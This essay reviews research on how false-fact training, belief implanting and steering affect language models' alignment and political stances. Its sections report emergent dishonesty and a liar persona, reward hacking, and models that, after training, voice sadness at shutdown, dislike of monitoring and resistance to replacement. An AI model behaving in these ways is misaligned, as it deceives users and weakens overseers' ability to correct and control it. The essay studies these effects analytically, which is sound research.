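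Several of these facts are political, so the experiment could also have tested stances. One training question is whether the referendum result was good for Britain. But the researchers measured only misalignment, not whether training a model on the claim that Remain won also makes it more favorable to the European Union. One could test this by asking the trained model to suppose that Leave won and then judge that result.

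### What twelve facts can support

The correlation of 0.96 leaves out Pluto, the one exception the researchers report. The Pluto model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Dropping the worst-fitting point raises almost any correlation, and one fact in 12 is a sizable share of the evidence. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.96 among 11 facts is about 0.85 to 0.99. For the 0.77, it is about 0.3 to 0.9, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

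Testing more facts would narrow these intervals but wouldn't establish causation. Well-known facts are both harder to overwrite and stranger to deny, so a model's surviving belief in the true fact might correlate with misalignment only because both increase with how well known the fact is.

The comparison of instructed and immersive training avoids this problem, because each fact serves as its own control. If the framing made no difference, one framing would produce more misalignment than the other on all 12 facts only about once in 2,000 tries. So the framing matters, but surviving belief can't be the whole reason, because among models with the same surviving belief, those with immersive training were still less misaligned. The researchers accept that belief alone doesn't predict the rate of misalignment.

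### A conflict or a liar?

A network trained to say that Remain won can fit the data by changing its stored referendum result, or by keeping that result and playing a character who lies about it. The model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, discussed earlier, had the same two options. If some networks lost the belief and kept their values, while others kept the belief and became dishonest, surviving belief and misalignment would rise together, as they did. But in that case the new character would cause the conflict between what the network believes and what it says, rather than the conflict causing the character.

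*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing as little as 1 percent misaligned examples into ordinary training data made models dishonest as a by-product, including saying things under pressure that they did not believe.

The liar explanation also predicts that training on answers that are further from the truth will do more damage. An honest person might answer 110 when the correct answer is 108, but would almost never put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose that 1 percent of the characters a network can play are liars, and that liars make mild and absurd errors 10 percent of the time each. If honest characters make the mild error 5 percent of the time, seeing it raises the probability that the character is a liar to only 2 percent. If they make the absurd error 0.01 percent of the time, seeing it raises that probability to 91 percent.

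The truth probe results pose another problem for the conflict explanation. In the experiment with single facts, models were less misaligned when the probe no longer favoured the truth. In the experiment with five grades, training data that was more wrong made the trained falsehoods harder for the probe to tell from the truth, yet the models became more misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reconcile these results by counting any disagreement between a model's free-form answers, its multiple-choice answers and the probe as a conflict. I think this makes the explanation too easy to confirm, because either a high or a low probe reading can count as support.

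The paper's own checks also suggest that the instructed answers carry signs of a dishonest speaker. For seven facts examined more closely, the instructed answers scored higher than the immersive ones on the sycophancy vector in all seven cases and clearly higher on dishonesty in four. This conflicts with the paper's summary, which is that neither content filters nor persona vectors can tell the two datasets apart. The summary is right about the filters, which flagged almost nothing in either dataset. A classifier that only counts words told the datasets apart 89 percent of the time, though only 60 percent for a fact it hadn't seen.

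A network can become misaligned without such traces. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong advice, without showing it any wrong answers to copy. The model became misaligned, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. They infer that training activates a character the model can already represent. The wrong advice was about health, law and car maintenance, though, where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

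They also found no sign that more obvious errors cause more misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o, subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders set aside as incoherent. Domingues and colleagues warn that any single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions.

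A better way to separate the explanations is to keep the false answers and change the reason for giving them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Conditional misalignment*, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers with a prompt explaining that it gives wrong answers on purpose, as if playing a game. One version of the data included the reasoning behind each answer, and another left it out. When tested with the same prompt, the models gave misaligned answers 3.1 percent of the time if trained with the reasoning and 6.3 percent if trained without it. Reasoning about how to give a wrong answer makes the conflict between belief and statement more explicit, so if the conflict explanation were right, it should have increased misalignment. The reasoning also makes the speaker's motive more innocent, which fits the liar explanation.

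Another of their results fits neither account as well. GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers, with a prompt that told it to be truthful about everything except trivia. When that prompt was present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time. Giving an innocent explanation for the lies made this misalignment less common but didn't eliminate it.

A cleaner test, which no known study has run, would train a model on instructed answers until it became misaligned, and only then teach it to believe the false fact. The model should recover if the conflict between its answers and its beliefs sustains the misalignment, but stay misaligned if it has learned to play a liar.

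### How deep an implanted belief goes

That test needs a reliable way to implant a belief. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum and colleagues, compares prompting, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true. It looks for three signs of real belief: whether the model uses the false fact in related tasks, whether it keeps asserting the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents true ones. To test whether a model used the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

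Direct edits did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up during a four-turn debate. Models trained on documents used and defended the fact unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

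Ordinary truth probes miss some of these differences because they tend to classify prompted falsehoods as true too. *Knowingly Wrong* uses a probe of this general kind, so a negative surviving belief after immersive training doesn't guarantee that the model would defend the falsehood in an argument. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on implanted facts. These classified most implanted falsehoods as false but failed on the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. Even where the stricter probes succeeded, they may have detected the odd wording of the invented documents rather than disbelief.

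A method that implants facts poorly can still change a model's other behaviour. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared a model's free-form answers before and after knowledge editing. They found reliable differences on about 41 of 135 groups of prompts about personality and behaviour. The differences were small, since even a judge that had read a description of a difference could tell the two models' answers apart only slightly better than chance.

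A belief can also pass the tests of depth without having the expected effect on values. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, but a prompt saying that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment. The researchers tried to get the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The trained model endorsed this view, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

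When it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misbehaviour that the model already had. Documents that created a new association worked as intended. Models that read texts linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances took on those stances when they learned to hack. Implanting a belief can therefore affect a model's later values, but the model's answers about that belief are a poor predictor of the effect.

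### Beliefs about itself

Some claims have more obvious implications for a model's preferences. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim that they are conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, though the training text mentioned none of this. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. All the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks.

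Nobody knows whether the claim is false, so this isn't quite training on a false fact. The new preferences could follow from the claim, or they could come with the conscious-machine character common in fiction. A similar kind of training can also affect accuracy. Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for expressing feelings and a sense of self, and compared them with copies rewarded for the opposite. The expressive models answered questions less truthfully. Both versions had the same kind of training, so the difference probably comes from what was rewarded.

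Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, used more neutral training data. They taught five open models what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its preferences or the running process, and when that thing would cease to exist. They removed any text that stated or implied a preference. Then they asked the models to approve or reject proposals. The second column shows the change in how often a model rejected a proposal to end the thing it identified with. The last two columns show how often it agreed to be shut down and replaced.

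| "I" refers to | Rejects ending it | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |

These answers mostly look like a new belief combined with an old value. A model that values its own continuation and believes it is its weights should object to losing them, but not to a shutdown if the same weights are running elsewhere. The training also made models more willing, on the whole, to give up things they didn't identify with, so it didn't simply make them more protective. This is compatible with the separability view, just as it would be if a model turned against a minimum wage because it had learned a higher figure for job losses.

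After training, the models approved making a pointless copy of an *unrelated* system 13 to 29 percent of the time, while the original models almost never did. This result is harder to explain, because no belief about what "I" refers to gives a reason to approve such a copy. Hao and Ho used one training run per model and forced choices in invented scenarios, so the models may simply have become more willing to approve proposals about copying.

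## Can a stance be changed while the facts are left alone?

If a method can change a model's stance without changing its facts, the two are separable in that model, at least for that purpose, even if ordinary fine-tuning disturbs both. A failure would prove much less, because a better method might succeed. Researchers have found several ways to limit the side effects of fine-tuning and steering, and some work fairly well on opinions, but researchers have hardly tested whether these methods leave the model's factual knowledge unchanged.

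The answer matters to companies that sell models to the US government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

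Vought, the White House budget director, gave agencies guidance on the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Digital Policy Alert lists it as taking effect in March 2026 and expiring in December 2027. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

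If stance and facts are separable, a vendor can correct a model's politics without making it less accurate. If they aren't, making the model more neutral may make it less accurate, or the reverse. The order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally* and allows for technical limitations, so it is unclear how it would treat a political lean that came from training a model to be accurate.

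### Freezing the political neurons

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*, units that each compute one number from a token's activation and use it to adjust that activation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that control political stance in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 6,000 questions on six topics, and each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones.

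They then ran both copies on the same text. If a neuron's output on a token is *a*ᵣ in the right-leaning copy and *a*ₗ in the left-leaning one, its score over *N* tokens is

*S* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵣ − *a*ₗ)²]

A neuron is *general* if it ranks in roughly the top 5 percent for all six topics, and *topic-specific* if it ranks that high for a topic but isn't general. About 4.35 percent of all neurons were general and about 0.65 percent were topic-specific, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons that ranked that high for one topic did so for all six.

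That overlap may have little to do with politics. Neurons that are very active on any text tend to differ more between any two copies of a model, and most of the neurons found were in the last layers, where the network is close to producing its output. Comparing a copy fine-tuned on formal answers with one fine-tuned on chatty answers would show how many of the same neurons differ even when the copies were not trained to differ politically.

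A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues copied the outputs of the general neurons from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote, and the original's answers moved right on all the topics. Copying the outputs of topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic.

Their remedy, *InhibitFT*, freezes the general neurons' weights during fine-tuning and trains the rest of the network. To measure how far a stance spreads, they had GPT-4o mini label answers as left (−1) or right (+1) and took the root mean square of the shifts on the five topics excluded from training. The table shows this spread for Llama 3.1 8B after right-leaning training.

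| Topic trained on | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

In this model, the spread fell by a third on average, from 0.63 to 0.42, with reductions ranging from 8 percent for science to 49 percent for crime. The paper describes the improvement as about 20 percent, which matches the absolute fall of 0.21 in this model. In the other three models, the spread fell by 35 to 40 percent. The trained topic still shifted about as much as before, so the method didn't work simply by weakening the training.

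Freezing more neurons made the results worse. When Zhang and colleagues widened the threshold from 5 to 25 percent, the spread from crime rose from 0.43 back to 0.70. They suggest that the wider threshold separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But the larger frozen set should include every neuron in the smaller one, so training could also have produced the same broad change through the unfrozen parts of the network. Any remedy that relies on freezing could have this problem.

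Zhang and colleagues checked whether answers were grammatical and relevant to the question, but not whether they were accurate, so a fluent answer that exaggerated job losses tenfold could score as well as a correct one. Their training data also mixes facts with values. One question asks whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people, which is largely an empirical matter, and the left-leaning answer cites disparities in arrests and sentencing. So although InhibitFT partly separates one political topic from another, it hasn't been shown to separate stances from facts.

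### Training for consistency

A model can be slanted without stating an opinion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5, which wrote a long critique of Christianity on request. Given the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

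To measure this, they made 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue that each subject was good and that it was bad. One AI judge compared the framing of the two answers in each pair, and another scored whether each answer did what the user asked. Both scores are necessary because a model can be consistent by hedging everything, which is unhelpful, or be helpful by adopting the slant of each prompt, which is manipulative.

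They then trained Qwen3 14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half rewarded direct, substantive answers. The other half asked for an account of a topic, and a judge placed each answer on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The reward for these was

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer scored 4 for balance at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. It scored 3 for helpfulness if it was substantive, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was broken. The total was the product of the two scores, so a balanced, substantive answer got 12, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a substantive but heavily slanted one 3.

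Consistency of framing rose from 21 to 62 percent and helpfulness from 52 to 95 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model tested. A prompt alone was less effective. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its consistency from 39 to 51 percent but lowered its helpfulness from 64 to 52 percent.

The training also changed the model's stances, although it targeted only framing and helpfulness. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between policy proposals and placed its choices on an axis built from the simulated preferences of American politicians and parties. Joe Biden is at −9.4 on this axis and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side.

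Training the model on how to discuss politics also changed the value it implicitly placed on people's lives. Before training, its trade-offs between white people's lives and those of other racial groups typically differed from equality by a factor of about 38. Afterwards, the factor was about 3. This is a welcome result, but it means the method wasn't selective.

Phan and colleagues say that the training preserves helpfulness, but they measured helpfulness on political prompts and report no test of factual accuracy. Their evaluation judge gives credit for named statistics, dates and court cases without looking them up, so an invented statistic could raise a model's score. This is a real risk, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive replies made a model's claims less accurate.

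There is also some reason to expect this training to leave the model's factual knowledge intact. Phan and colleagues told the model that wrote the left- and right-leaning examples not to make incorrect claims, so the midpoint should lie between two selective but accurate accounts. But they acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. A model trained towards the middle could become too hesitant about a claim that the evidence clearly supports, and their tests might not detect this.

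### Filters and conditions

With steering, a researcher can reject vectors that change too much. Siu and colleagues, whose steering against hallucination shifted models' politics, used a filter based on *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token before steering (*p*) and after it (*q*):

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Suppose an unsteered model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. If steering changes these to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence is 0.05. If it makes them equal, the divergence is 0.19. Siu and colleagues measured the average divergence on ordinary instructions and discarded any combination of layer and strength for which it exceeded 0.1. Without the filter, steering against hallucination and refusals was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

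*Conditional steering* replaces the filter with a test on each prompt. The researcher adds the vector only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction for the kind of prompt that needs steering. This generally reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering, with little or no loss of effectiveness. It worked poorly for social bias, because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. In Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against contradicting a supplied text still made the model more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests.

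Siu and colleagues never steered a model's politics, but if their safeguards were used there, both would protect facts far from politics better than facts close to it. A condition that detects political prompts would leave steering off for a question about Hanoi, but would probably turn it on for a question about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, which is where a distorted fact is most likely. The filter would pass a vector that changed only disputed facts, because such a vector would hardly affect ordinary instructions. Adding factual questions about political topics to the prompts it checks could improve the filter.

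Studies that do steer a model's politics have used weaker checks. *Steering Towards Fairness* reports that adding a combined vector at five layers halved its measure of social bias in English. A reply gets full marks on the paper's quality score if it has 10 to 200 words, a varied vocabulary and at least one grammatical sentence, whether or not it is true.

### Mixing in ordinary data

A simpler way to limit how far fine-tuning on one topic shifts a model's stances on others is to mix in general data. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 separately on their left- and right-leaning economics answers, each mixed with an equal amount of general helpful-assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift on other topics, and the shift was still statistically significant on all ten. The right-leaning model's shift was significant on only two.

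The results don't show why the remedy worked better on one side. General assistant data may pull a model back towards its usual persona, and GPT-4.1's usual persona leans slightly left, so the right-leaning model was further from it. A shift that isn't statistically significant may also be small rather than absent.

Diluting the training data with other data can reduce the spread of a stance simply because the model learns less. Suppose training meant to change a model's economic views moves them by 0.4 and also moves its views on crime by 0.2. If dilution reduces these shifts to 0.2 and 0.1, it has halved both the intended change and the spread, so the training is no more selective. A fair test would train one model with the added data and one without it until their economic views had moved equally far, then compare how far their views on crime had moved.

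Graham and colleagues' arithmetic test can't show whether the mixed data preserved the model's knowledge of political facts, but data chosen for that purpose might preserve it. For example, a developer could mix opinion columns against the minimum wage with factual questions about wages and employment, giving the correct answers whichever side they support. The model would then have to learn the stance without the factual errors that might otherwise come with it.

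### Taking truth out of a stance vector

Steering allows a more direct approach, which is to subtract the part of a stance vector that points along the truth direction. If *s* is the stance vector and *t* is the truth direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

*s*′ = *s* − (*s·t*)*t*

For example, if *s* is (0.6, 0.8) and *t* is (1, 0), then *s*′ is (0, 0.8). Adding *s*′ to an activation does not change the truth probe's reading at that layer.

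The push can still affect how later layers represent truth. Ong and colleagues predict such side effects with the formula (*Wv*)·*r*, where *v* is the push, *W* stands for the layers in between and *r* is a later truth probe. Because this equals *v*·(*W*ᵀ*r*), a researcher can remove the predicted effect by subtracting the part of *v* that lies along *W*ᵀ*r*.

In the earlier example, *v* was (1, 0), *r* was (0, 1) and the layers in between added half of the first number to the second. *W*ᵀ*r* is therefore (0.5, 1), and removing the part of *v* that lies along it leaves (0.8, −0.4). The layers in between turn this into (0.8, 0), so the predicted effect on truth falls from 0.5 to zero, while most of the intended push remains.

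The correction can only be as accurate as the prediction, which was often wrong about individual side effects. The model may also represent truth along several directions, each of which would need to be removed. If a model opposes a higher minimum wage partly because it expects large job losses, removing everything related to truth might weaken the steering along with the side effect. That would suggest the vector had been working partly by changing beliefs.

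### Training for both at once

A developer could train for neutrality and accuracy together instead of protecting the facts while changing the stance, but no known study has done this and reported both results. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem, slanted summaries of a supplied text. It reports that asking the model to reason step by step brought summaries written under a biased prompt close to their neutral baseline. This result concerns faithfulness to a document, which is different from accuracy about the world.

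Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political stances and factuality for future work. They also think full neutrality is impossible, because giving every view an equal chance could mean defending Nazism. A developer would therefore have to decide which questions call for balance and which have an answer the model should give.

Phan and colleagues' reward could cover both aims if it were multiplied by a third factor, for accuracy, that is 0 if a fact-checker finds a serious error and 1 otherwise. A balanced but false answer would then get no reward. The developer would need to test the trained model on questions with known answers, half favouring one side and half the other, and count the errors in each half separately. If the model's stance moved to the centre and neither count rose, that would be good evidence that its stance could change without making its factual answers worse.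 The developer could then retrain a truth probe on the new model to check whether the model's internal representation of those facts had also stayed the same.
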